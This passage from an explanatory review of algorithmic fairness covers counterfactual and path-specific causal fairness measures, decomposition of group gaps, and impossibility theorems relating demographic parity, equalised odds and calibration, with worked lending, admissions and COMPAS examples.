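Several newer methods relax the assumption that group membership shifts everyone by the same amount. Suppose better schools also widen the spread of scores, so that X = 60 + 10A + (1 + A)U. The applicant with A = 0 and a score of 65 still has U = 5, but with A = 1 she would have scored 60 + 10 + 10 = 80. The Level 3 method would give 75. Matching ranks gives the right answer if U has the same distribution in both groups. If 65 is better than 70% of the scores in her own group, her counterfactual score is the one better than 70% of the scores in the other group.

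*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies rank matching to decisions that repeat over time. Its example is a 12-week programme for patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week, an algorithm chooses between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a human counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reports. According to earlier research, Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the algorithm could wrongly deny them calls from a counsellor. The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of every group and bases the decision on the full set of estimates, which does not depend on the patient's actual group. It requires only that a higher value of the background variable always produces a higher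 report. This assumption is weaker than additive errors, but it still means that a person would keep the same rank in another group, which nobody can check for any individual.

Optimal transport, the mathematical theory behind the earthmover distance, extends this idea to several features at once. It describes how to turn one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. An analyst maps the features of one group onto those of the other and treats the point where an applicant lands as her counterfactual. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) adapts the approach to categorical features. It also describes a sequential version, which follows the order of the variables in a causal graph. An analyst who uses the version without a graph in effect attributes every difference between the groups to the protected attribute.

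Optimal transport can also correct a finished predictor without retraining it. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) do this by comparing students who have the same estimated ability. They prove that, in their causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among such students. Suppose a woman has a predicted grade of 62, higher than 70% of women with the same estimated ability, and the man at the same rank among men with that ability has a predicted grade of 70. If the two groups are the same size, both predictions become 66.

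The researchers tried this correction on the law-school data for black and white students. When they estimated ability with the 2017 Level 2 model, the correction raised the original predictor's error by 5.4% and left 0.9% of its unfairness. Fair K raised the error by 8.6% and left 0.15% of the unfairness. When they estimated ability with a neural network, the correction raised the error by only 0.2% but left 20% of the unfairness. The added error and the remaining unfairness therefore depend heavily on how the analyst estimates ability, which nobody has measured. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate is poor.

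They also make it easier to choose a partial correction. If the original predictor is the best possible one, averaging its predictions with the fully corrected ones leaves a quarter of the unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full correction would add.

### Matching and individual fairness

Loftus and colleagues relate their measure to individual fairness through matching, a common way to estimate the effect of a treatment. A statistician pairs each treated person with an untreated one who is similar in every variable that the treatment could not have affected, and uses the second person's outcome as the counterfactual for the first. If the protected attribute is the treatment, the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 65 matches the one with A = 1 and a score of 75, because both have U = 5. If a regulator defines the distance between two applicants as the difference in their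 U, individual fairness requires the college to treat this pair alike.

The causal model thus gives the regulator a principled way to choose a distance, which individual fairness mainly lacked, but people who could not agree on a distance now have to agree on a causal model. The two measures still differ, because individual fairness applies to every pair of applicants, while matching involves only the closest pairs. A college that admits applicants with U = 5.1 and refuses those with U = 4.9 can satisfy counterfactual fairness, but it violates individual fairness under a strict distance.

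### Combining rival causal models

Researchers have not settled on a causal model even for the law-school data. *FairPFN* (2025) adds an arrow from GPA to LSAT score and another from LSAT score to first-year grade. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses an algorithm to infer the graph from the data, with the constraints that race and gender have no causes in the graph and that the grade has no effects. Such choices can change whether a classifier is judged fair. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on artificial data in which some assumptions about the graph strengthened the evidence of discrimination against one group, while forbidding certain arrows from the protected attribute to other features removed that evidence.

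*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner et al., 2017) proposes a way to make predictions that are roughly fair under several causal models at once. In its example, a university wants to predict which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, which leaves less time to study. Experts may disagree about whether race also affects study time in other ways, and about whether having a job directly lowers the chance of graduating on time. Some may also consider study time a fair basis for prediction even if race influences it, a view that path-specific measures can accommodate.

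Requiring exact fairness under every causal model usually rules out every useful predictor. Suppose one expert thinks that belonging to the advantaged group adds 10 points to the test score, and another thinks it adds 6. A linear predictor wX + vA, where X is the test score and A is group membership, is fair under the first model only if 10w + v = 0, and under the second only if 6w + v = 0. Both equations hold only when w and v are zero, so the college has to make the same prediction for everyone.

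Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small discrepancy, ε, between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. If the college allows a discrepancy of one point, it can use 0.5 × (X − 8A) plus a constant as its prediction. Changing a person's group then raises the prediction by one point under the first model and lowers it by one point under the second. The college can use the score again, but with half the weight it would have if the experts agreed. For models in which the features do not determine the background variables exactly, a second tolerance, δ, limits the probability that the discrepancy exceeds ε.

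To find such a predictor, the training algorithm minimises

average prediction error + λ × (sum over the models of the average discrepancy in excess of ε)

The analyst uses the smallest value of λ that satisfies the tolerances. Russell and colleagues reject averaging the fair predictors from the different models, because the average could be badly unfair under any one of those models. Their method needs counterfactuals only during training, so the finished predictor can work from ordinary features.

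They tested the method with the Level 2 and Level 3 models of the law-school data, and with two models of the COMPAS data that differed in what influences the COMPAS score. They required the tolerances to hold for at least 95% of individuals under both models of each dataset. In the law-school test, accuracy fell as the tolerance became stricter. In the COMPAS test, the predictors still clearly outperformed a constant prediction when the tolerances were strict.

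A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still requires a finite list of candidate models, with no explanation of where the list should come from. This limitation is serious because the guarantee covers only the models on the list. If membership of the advantaged group adds 2 points to the test score, rather than 10 or 6, the compromise predictor will shift by 3 points when a person's group changes, three times the discrepancy the college meant to allow.

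## Causal measures based on pathways and on the effects of decisions

Counterfactual fairness treats every causal route from a protected attribute to a prediction as unfair. Path-specific measures let people choose which routes count as unfair. The standard example is the 1973 Berkeley case described earlier, in which the university admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants, although men and women were admitted at about equal rates within each department.

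Sex could have influenced these decisions directly, if departments treated women differently from men with the same record (sex → admission), or indirectly, through the choice of department (sex → department → admission). The roughly equal admission rates within departments suggest that most of the gap came through the choice of department.

Whether the gap was fair then depends on how applicants came to choose their departments. Loftus and colleagues note that an analyst can call the indirect route fair by assuming that applicants chose freely, and many analysts would agree. But this assumption doesn't explain why sex affected the choice. Anyone who traces women's choices to their upbringing and schooling can accept the same figures and still call the gap unfair. Counterfactual fairness also counts the gap as unfair, because changing an applicant's sex would change which department she was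 likely to choose.

### Testing the Berkeley figures for direct discrimination

The claim that departments treated men and women alike also rests on the assumption that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of department and the decision. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original analysis, by Peter Bickel and colleagues, that a factor such as an applicant's state of residence could have influenced both. If the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men who applied there, equal admission rates would mean that the department held women to a higher standard.

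Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, developed tests that allow for such hidden factors. Without them, the usual definitions of "no direct effect" all lead to one simple test, whether admission is independent of sex within departments. With them, the test is different. If sex has no direct effect, each person would meet the same fate in a given department, admission or rejection, as a man or as a woman. The people who would get in and the people who would not are separate sets, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%. For every department d, therefore,

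max P(applies to d and gets in) + max P(applies to d and does not) ≤ 1

where each maximum is the larger of the men's share and the women's share. Suppose 90% of each sex apply to one department, which admits 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Then 72% of all men apply there and get in, 72% of all women apply there and do not, and the sum is 144%. Only a direct effect of sex can explain this, provided that the hidden factors are unrelated to sex among applicants as a whole.

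The Berkeley data passed the test. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of underlying rates that were plausible given the counts for the six largest departments, and none violated the condition. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these records because either a fair or an unfair process could have produced them.

A violation was never likely, however, because the sum for a department can't exceed the share of men who apply there plus the share of women who do. A department can fail the test only if the average of those two shares is more than half. The test can detect gross discrimination where nearly everyone applies to the same department, but at a university with many departments, passing it is very weak evidence of fairness.

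### Three ways in which causal measures differ

Loftus and colleagues sort causal measures along three dimensions, one of which is whether a measure concerns individuals or groups. A group measure needs weaker assumptions because it compares only average results, but people usually think of fairness as something owed to individuals.

Measures also differ in whether they need explicit structural equations, with background variables such as a student's knowledge, or only a causal graph and some independence assumptions. Some measures help a developer build a new predictor, while others explain how an existing process produced a gap. Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals, uses explicit equations and is used to build predictors. The alternatives omit at least one of these features, usually to avoid untestable assumptions.

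### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, work at the group level and describe two attitudes to causal routes. The sceptical attitude is to suspect every route from the protected attribute to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, which the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is the choice of department at Berkeley. If any route avoids all the resolving variables, the prediction shows "unresolved discrimination". Ruling this out is a causal counterpart of demographic parity if the analyst accepts no resolving variables, and of equalised odds if the analyst accepts only the true outcome as one.

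No observational criterion can detect unresolved discrimination in general, even in the most accurate possible predictor. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this using Hardt and colleagues' two imaginary lenders, one of which uses home language and the other wealth. The lenders' data have the same joint distribution, but Kilbertus and colleagues draw a different causal graph for each.

A more benevolent analyst permits every route except those that pass through a proxy, such as a name or a person's visible features. Proxies have a practical advantage here. Nobody can assign race in an experiment, but researchers have sent employers identical résumés under different names. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if interventions on the proxy P leave the distribution of predictions unchanged:

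P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

Leaving the name out of the inputs is enough only if names don't affect the other features. Suppose applicants with foreign-sounding names (P = 1) have two years less work experience, X, because earlier employers rejected them for their names. A score based on experience alone would still put them at a disadvantage because of their names. In a linear score, the employer can cancel this effect by using X + 2P, which adds back the two lost years. The condition does not address any effect of ethnicity on experience that occurs independently of names.

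Loftus and colleagues restate the measure using an intervention on the protected attribute A. They give the example of a lending rule that would approve half the population only if they belonged to group a, and the other half only if they belonged to group b. This rule satisfies the restated measure, yet changing A would reverse the prediction for every individual. Comparing only people with the same features does not help when A affects those features, because changing a person's A would also change their features.

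The same example works with a name in place of A, so it also counts against the original version. The problem is less serious for simple linear scores such as X + 2P, because in the linear model above a name shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If the average effect is zero, each person's effect is zero too. The problem arises when an attribute helps some people and harms others, and a flexible learning algorithm can easily produce rules that do this.

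### Removing forbidden routes from a prediction

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive feature on an outcome along "disallowed" causal pathways. They find support in a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". For a woman, this means asking how the employer would have treated her if she had been a man with the same qualifications. Statisticians call the average effect of such a change the natural direct effect.

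Their case against purely statistical measures is an imaginary employer in a state that prohibits discrimination over past convictions. The employer hires the following shares of applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a conviction | 6% | 1% |
| Without a conviction | 20% | 5% |

Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. Overall, the employer hires about 6% of people with convictions and 5% of people without. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of people without. The overall rates hide this penalty because most people with convictions are men, whom the employer prefers. Comparing applicants of the same sex would reveal the penalty, but this is possible only if someone has recorded the confounder, which here is sex.

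To remove discrimination, Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", a probability distribution that is as close as possible to the real one while the effect along the disallowed routes lies within preset limits, usually zero. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The analyst makes predictions from the fair distribution. If the data and the causal graph don't determine the size of the disallowed effect, Nabi and Shpitser prefer no correction for now to one that preserves discrimination.

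A worked example shows where the methods part. Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley graph with a source of funding that also depends on sex. Suppose a student's funding, in thousands of dollars, is

F = 10 + 4A + 6D + U

where A is 1 for men, D is 1 for science departments and U covers everything else. The university predicts a student's final mark as 50 + 2A + F + 5D. It accepts any influence of sex through the choice of department, including the funding that comes with the department. It rejects the direct influence of sex on the prediction, worth 2 points to men, and the influence of sex on funding within a department, worth 4. The path-specific effect along the forbidden routes is therefore 6 points.

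In the fair world, this effect would be zero. But new students come from the real world, where men receive more funding than women in the same department. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this mismatch as a key difficulty of the approach. To address it, Nabi and Shpitser average over variables that lie on a forbidden route, so the university would ignore how much funding each student actually has. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this discards information about individuals. For example, a student who won a large grant on merit would get no credit for it.

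Chiappa and Gillam instead correct the prediction. In its simplest form, their method subtracts the path-specific effect from the ordinary prediction. Taking 6 points from every man's mark turns the formula into 50 + (F − 4A) + 5D. The university still uses each student's funding, but without the $4,000 that men receive because they are men. Loftus and colleagues object that it is unclear in what sense either method's predictions are the most accurate fair ones. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) addresses this by minimising expected loss subject to a limit on the forbidden effect.

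The review's own version extends counterfactual fairness and applies to each person's whole distribution of predictions rather than to an average. For a person whose actual group is a, and for any other group a′, it requires

P(Ŷ(a′, F(a′, D(a)), D(a)) = y | F, D, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, F(a, D(a)), D(a)) = y | F, D, A = a)

This counterfactual is nested because the department, D(a), stays as it is under the person's actual sex, while funding and the prediction respond as if the person's sex were different. For example, if a woman in a science department has $18,000 of funding, her U is 18 − 10 − 6 = 2. As a man in the same department, she would have 10 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 22, or $22,000. A prediction based on raw funding would therefore change, which breaks the rule, but predictions based on her department or on F − 4A would stay the same.

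The method also works when there is no simple formula to subtract. The university calculates what each student's funding would be as a woman and as a man, here 18 and 22, and gives both numbers to any learning algorithm, together with the department and U. A woman and a man with the same U in the same department have actual funding of 18 and 22 respectively, but the algorithm receives the same pair of numbers for both, so it cannot treat them differently. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that path-specific fairness with every route forbidden is the same as counterfactual fairness, given the same features.

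None of these methods determines which routes to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate for hiring construction workers but not accountants, so the same route can be fair for one job and discriminatory for another. Allowing a route can also permit disparities that people did not intend to accept. Bickel and colleagues found that women tended to enter less well-funded fields. A university that allows the route through departments also accepts that difference in funding, even if it removes differences within departments.

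### Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Other researchers use causal pathways to explain an existing gap between groups. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) proposed dividing the gap into a direct part, an indirect part and a spurious part, which comes from a common cause of the attribute and the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) developed this into a general method in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, and a year later they used it to reconcile demographic parity with predictive parity.

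They motivate the method with two accounts of a college that admits men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while other departments admit 10%. Sex has no other effect on admission. In the second, the department makes no difference, and the college admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The college discriminates directly only in the second account. Admission rates by department would distinguish the two accounts, but demographic parity ignores those rates.

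An invented example with all three parts shows how the division works. Applicants to a Chinese university have a baseline admission chance of 10%. Being a man adds 3 percentage points, applying to a science department adds 50, and coming from a city adds 10. As before, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. In addition, 60% of the men and 40% of the women come from cities, because the one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas, raised the proportion of boys there.

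| Applicants | Admission rate |
|---|---|
| Women as they are | 39% |
| The same women, if the university treated them as men but they kept their departments | 42% |
| The same women, if they had also chosen departments as men do | 52% |
| Men as they are | 54% |

The direct part of the 15-point gap is therefore 3 points, the indirect part is 10 and the spurious part is 2. Only the last step compares different people, and it captures the difference in where men and women come from. In this example the effects add up. When they interact, for instance if only science departments favour men, the sizes of the direct and indirect parts depend on which change comes first, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the results of the two orders.

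Dividing the total effect into parts can reveal unfairness that the total hides. In one example, women at a company perform better than men by one unit, and a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair. But she would have performed worse as a man, and the direct part of the effect shows that the company underpays her. This is a strong objection to relying on counterfactual fairness alone, at least where performance is a legitimate basis for pay.

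The average direct effect can also hide discrimination. Suppose a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. If half the applicants are young, the average direct effect is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals the discrimination.

A developer who removes the total gap may therefore leave its parts in place. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, in a broad class of linear models, the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity almost never has direct, indirect and spurious effects of exactly zero. They also tested three standard methods for achieving demographic parity on the COMPAS data. All three substantially reduced the gap between racial groups, but none eliminated all of the underlying effects.

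### Business necessity and the dispute over spurious gaps

Plečko and Bareinboim's method accounts for business necessity, the legitimate-purpose defence in disparate-impact cases. The analyst lists the variables that the organisation may use even though they are related to the protected attribute. A direct effect counts as evidence of disparate treatment, whatever is on the list. An indirect or spurious effect counts as evidence of disparate impact unless the variables that carry it are on the list.

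For the Chinese university, the 3-point direct effect is evidence of disparate treatment. The 10-point indirect effect is excused under the list if the university can justify having different admission rates in different departments. Otherwise, it is evidence of disparate impact. The calculation shows how much of the gap depends on this defence, but a court must decide whether the defence succeeds. Dividing up the gap also doesn't show whether a less discriminatory practice is available.

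Researchers disagree about the remaining 2 points. Loftus and colleagues would not call them unfair to women, because the applicant's sex did not cause them. In their view, anyone who objects to city dwellers' advantage should add location to the list of protected attributes.

Plečko and Bareinboim object that protecting every common cause requires measuring them all, which is often impossible. In the COMPAS data, race is correlated with age and sex, but possible common causes are missing from the records. In their other example, redlining, race and location may be correlated for historical reasons that nobody can fully model, and an analysis that leaves out spurious effects would miss the resulting gap.

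If the data include the common cause, location, the two approaches can reach the same result, since protecting location and refusing to accept it as a justification both remove its influence. But by default, Loftus and colleagues accept a spurious gap until someone argues for protecting another attribute, while Plečko and Bareinboim require a justification from the start. That requirement seems safer for an audit, which aims to find gaps that need explaining. It is less convincing as part of a definition of discrimination, because a correlation in the applicant pool may have nothing to do with how anyone treated women.

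### Measures that vary the decision

Other causal measures leave the protected attribute unchanged and are based on what would have happened under a different decision. Ordinary equalised odds can be misleading when a decision affects the outcome. If a court detains a dangerous defendant, he can't commit a crime in the community, so the records may show that he did not reoffend, which makes his detention look like a mistake.

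The remedy is to use potential outcomes in place of the recorded one. Let Ŷ now stand for a college's decision, with 1 for admission and 0 for refusal. Y(1) is whether an applicant would earn a degree if the college admitted her, and Y(0) is whether she would earn one, perhaps elsewhere, if it refused her. The family has three main members:

- Counterfactual equalised odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y(1), requires that applicants who would earn a degree if admitted have the same chance of admission in every group, and likewise for applicants who would not.
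- Counterfactual predictive parity, Y(1) ⊥ A | Ŷ = 0, requires that the share of refused applicants who would have earned a degree if admitted is the same in every group.
- Principal fairness, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1), requires equal chances of admission among people whom the decision would affect in the same way.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply:

| | Group a: applicants | Group a: admitted | Group b: applicants | Group b: admitted |
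|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would earn a degree either way | 40 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Would earn a degree only if admitted | 20 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Would not earn a degree either way | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In each group, 60 people would earn a degree if admitted, and the college admits 30 of them and nobody else, so counterfactual equalised odds holds. It refuses 70 people in each group, 30 of whom would have earned a degree if admitted, so counterfactual predictive parity also holds. But principal fairness fails, because among applicants who would earn a degree only if admitted, the college admits 25% in group a and 62.5% in group b. Most of the people it admits in group a would have earned a degree anyway.

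Principal fairness fits best when the decision is meant to help, such as offering a place on a course or a medical treatment, because it separates people who need the help from people who would do equally well without it. For predicting risk, it is usually enough to consider the outcome under one fixed decision, such as whether a defendant would reoffend if released.

Measures based on the effects of decisions have a practical advantage over those that vary race or sex. A college could admit some borderline applicants at random and see how they do, whereas no experiment can assign someone's race. But the college never observes Y(1) for the people it refuses. To estimate it from ordinary records, an analyst must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Principal fairness requires a further assumption, for example that admission never prevents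 anyone from earning a degree, because nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person, even in a randomised trial.

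## Which statistical measures can hold together

The bank in the lending example satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity and predictive parity. A more accurate classifier could not satisfy all three, because even a perfect one would violate demographic parity. When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies one of these conditions will nearly always violate the others.

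### From base rates to error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived one of these conflicts from a single equation. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. Then, in every group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 100, the classifier finds 100p × TPR true positives. It also produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Dividing the total number of false positives by the 100(1 − p) actual negatives gives the false positive rate.

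In group a of the lending example, half the applicants would repay and the predictive value is 80%, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In group b, only 20% would repay and the predictive value is 50%. If the bank raises that value to 80%, so that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, and still approves 80% of the repayers in group b, the false positive rate there must fall to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. For every 100 applicants in group b, the bank then approves 16 repayers and 4 non-repayers, and a non-repayer in group a is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group b. Keeping group b's false positive rate at 20% would mean approving 16 non-repayers per 100 applicants. A predictive value of 80% would then require approving 64 repayers, but group b has only 20.

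If two groups have the same predictive value and true positive rate, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their base-rate odds, p/(1 − p). More accurate predictions make both false positive rates smaller but leave this ratio unchanged.

In Chouldechova's version of the COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A label with a predictive value of 60% and a true positive rate of 70% in both groups would therefore have a false positive rate of 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. A designer can choose which of the three measures differs between the groups, but cannot make all three equal. If the predictive value were 60% and the false positive rate 30% in both groups, the true positive rate would be 43% for black defendants and 70% for white defendants.

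Chouldechova also shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between groups by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. By ProPublica's figures, if the label added ten months in jail, the average penalty would be about two months longer for black non-reoffenders than for white ones.

Summaries of this result often omit an exception. Matsui Smola and Smola note that equal error rates and equal predictive values are compatible whenever a classifier has no false positives. Suppose the bank approves only the safest fifth of good borrowers, 10 people in group a and 4 in group b. In both groups, the true positive rate is 20%, the false positive rate is zero and the predictive value is 100%, although the classifier is far from perfect. But Chouldechova's condition covers only positive predictions. Among the people refused,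 40 of 90 in group a would have repaid, compared with 16 of 96 in group b, so a refused applicant is still more likely to be a good borrower in group a.

### Scores, and the three pairs of conditions

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider calibration within each group and two balance conditions. The balance conditions require people with a positive outcome to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people with a negative outcome. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

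The proof needs two equations. Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive one. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. For the two lending groups, this gives

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions, including the uninformative one where everyone gets the same score. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to an algorithm's.

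The same kind of averaging shows that any two of the three basic conditions conflict when base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this for each pair.

- **Demographic parity and equalised odds.** A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the bank this is 0.3 × 0.6, which is the 18-point gap in approvals. It disappears only if TPR equals FPR, and the prediction then carries no information about who will repay.
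- **Equalised odds and sufficiency.** Replace each score by the share of people with that score who have a positive outcome. Under sufficiency this share is the same in both groups, and its average in each group is the base rate. Under equalised odds, the averages for the two groups differ by the gap in base rates times the difference between the average for positives and the average for negatives. That difference must therefore be 1, so the prediction is perfect.
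- **Demographic parity and sufficiency.** Sufficiency again makes each group's average equal to its base rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same distribution of scores, and so the same average. The base rates would have to be equal, so no score at all meets both conditions, not even a perfect one.

These proofs rely on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose a bank instead predicts how many payments, from one to four, a borrower will miss. Some borrowers are equally likely to miss one or two and get a score of 1.5. The rest are equally likely to miss three or four and get a score of 3.5. The predictions are imperfect, and if half of group a and a fifth of group b get the higher score, the groups also have different average outcomes. Yet a given score implies the same chance of each outcome in both groups, and people who miss the same number of payments get the same score. *An Accounting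 Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives conditions under which the conflict does and does not carry over to numerical outcomes.

### The same conflict in educational testing

Test researchers had found these conflicts by the early 1970s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes a decade of work that began after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. At the start of that decade, Anne Cleary proposed a criterion close to sufficiency. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that it ignored how error rates vary with base rates. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. The bank fails this test because the ratio is 50/50 in group a and 32/20 in group b.

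Richard Darlington put the rival criteria into a common form the same year. Each one determines how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Suppose that group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2, and test score and outcome a correlation of 0.5. The criteria then require the following:

| Criterion | Closest modern measure | Correlation of group and score |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | Sufficiency | 0.4 |
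| Thorndike's | None | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third | Equalised odds | 0.1 |
| Darlington's fourth | Demographic parity | 0 |

The match with modern measures is exact if the variables follow a normal distribution. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only when the test predicts perfectly or when group and outcome are uncorrelated. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the first and third values, but Darlington doubted that a compromise would please anyone.

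Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered what is now called equalised odds. They rejected it, partly because they mistakenly argued that it requires equal base rates. Research on such criteria then largely stopped. Several researchers had concluded that the criteria expressed different values and that statistics could not be used to choose between them. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the criteria with an explicit calculation of social benefit. When Cole looked back on the field in 2001, it had still not agreed on how to tell whether a test was fair.

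### Why a finite checklist leaves differences unchecked

Matsui Smola and Smola extend the problem from particular pairs to any finite list of criteria. Their theorem covers criteria that compare two groups on the average of some function of people's features. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the classifier approves and 0 for everyone else.

The argument represents the difference between the two groups' data geometrically, as an arrow, and each criterion as a direction for measuring it. The groups pass a criterion if the arrow has no length in that direction. A vertical arrow, for example, has no length to the north or east, so measuring only in those two directions would not detect it. When features can take infinitely many values, the space has infinitely many independent directions, and any finite list of criteria leaves some unmeasured. If the arrow has any length,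 measuring along the arrow itself will reveal a violation.

A small example shows both how this works and where it stops.

| Income band | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 30% |
| Second | 25% | 20% |
| Third | 25% | 20% |
| Highest | 25% | 30% |

A bank that lends to the top two bands approves half of each group. If the bands are numbered from 1 to 4, the average band number is also the same in both groups. But the share in the highest band differs, so a bank that lends only to that band violates demographic parity. With four bands, groups that match on all three measures must have identical distributions. The theorem applies in full only when the features have infinitely many possible values.

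A few well-chosen criteria can capture most of the difference between groups. In the COMPAS data, two criteria accounted for about 90% of the squared difference between black and white defendants. Reaching the same share took 12 criteria in one income data set and 30 in another. However, a computer selected these criteria to capture the most variation in the data, and they don't correspond to any measure that a court or lender would recognise.

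Transforming the features to hide group membership, then letting developers train any classifier on the result, doesn't solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and the new features have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, the features carry no information about the outcome. The proof is the same as the one for demographic parity and equalised odds, with features in place of predictions.

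Partial removal is possible at a price. For a yes-or-no decision, the price is

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

The lending classifier is at this limit, since 0.18/0.3 is 0.6. To halve the gap in approvals while keeping error rates equal, the bank must halve TPR − FPR. It could do so by refusing a random half of the people it now approves. Approval rates would fall to 25% and 16%, and nobody in either group would be better off.

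### Whether a violated criterion means unfair treatment

Some criterion will always fail when the groups' features differ, but that alone doesn't give anyone grounds for complaint. In the income example, the groups' incomes differ in spread. This doesn't affect approval rates while the bank lends to the top two bands, but it would if the bank raised its threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that the importance of a difference depends on the application.

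Their further claim that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm is too strong. The redlining bank would have approved far more of the same applicants from group b if it had used income as well as neighbourhood. Identical data would not guarantee fair treatment either, as the bank that approved only even application numbers showed. Their framework leaves out individual and causal fairness, the measures that would detect such arbitrariness.

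The older theorems also raise the question of which conditions fairness requires. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that almost any set of risk scores is open to natural criticisms of bias, but whether those criticisms succeed depends on the answer. Hedden accepts calibration and rejects the other statistical criteria, so the theorems pose no dilemma for him. Someone who distrusts the recorded outcomes may want only demographic parity, and has no dilemma either. The theorems are a serious problem for people who consider at least two of the conditions necessary, and they give everyone else a reason to say which condition they would give up.

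### How far approximate versions can go

Few lenders or courts need fairness measures to be exactly equal between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched a grid of possible error rates and predictive values for combinations in which false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were all similar between groups. They found 3,640 combinations when each measure had to be equal and 199,314 when it could differ by up to ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations for base rates less than 20 points apart. There were more when base rates were close to 50% and when predictive values were high.

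They then looked for such solutions in five real data sets. For each, they used an optimisation program to search for a list of people of a given size, 30% of whom were false positives, that satisfied all three conditions. Eight of the 16 comparisons they highlight allowed a list of any size, six allowed only some sizes, and two allowed none. The table gives some of the results.

| Outcome | Base rates | Possible list size, as a share of everyone |
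|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | Any |
| Mathematics test, Ukraine | Rural 40%, urban 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German test, Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |
| Ukrainian test, Ukraine | Women 4%, men 11% | None |

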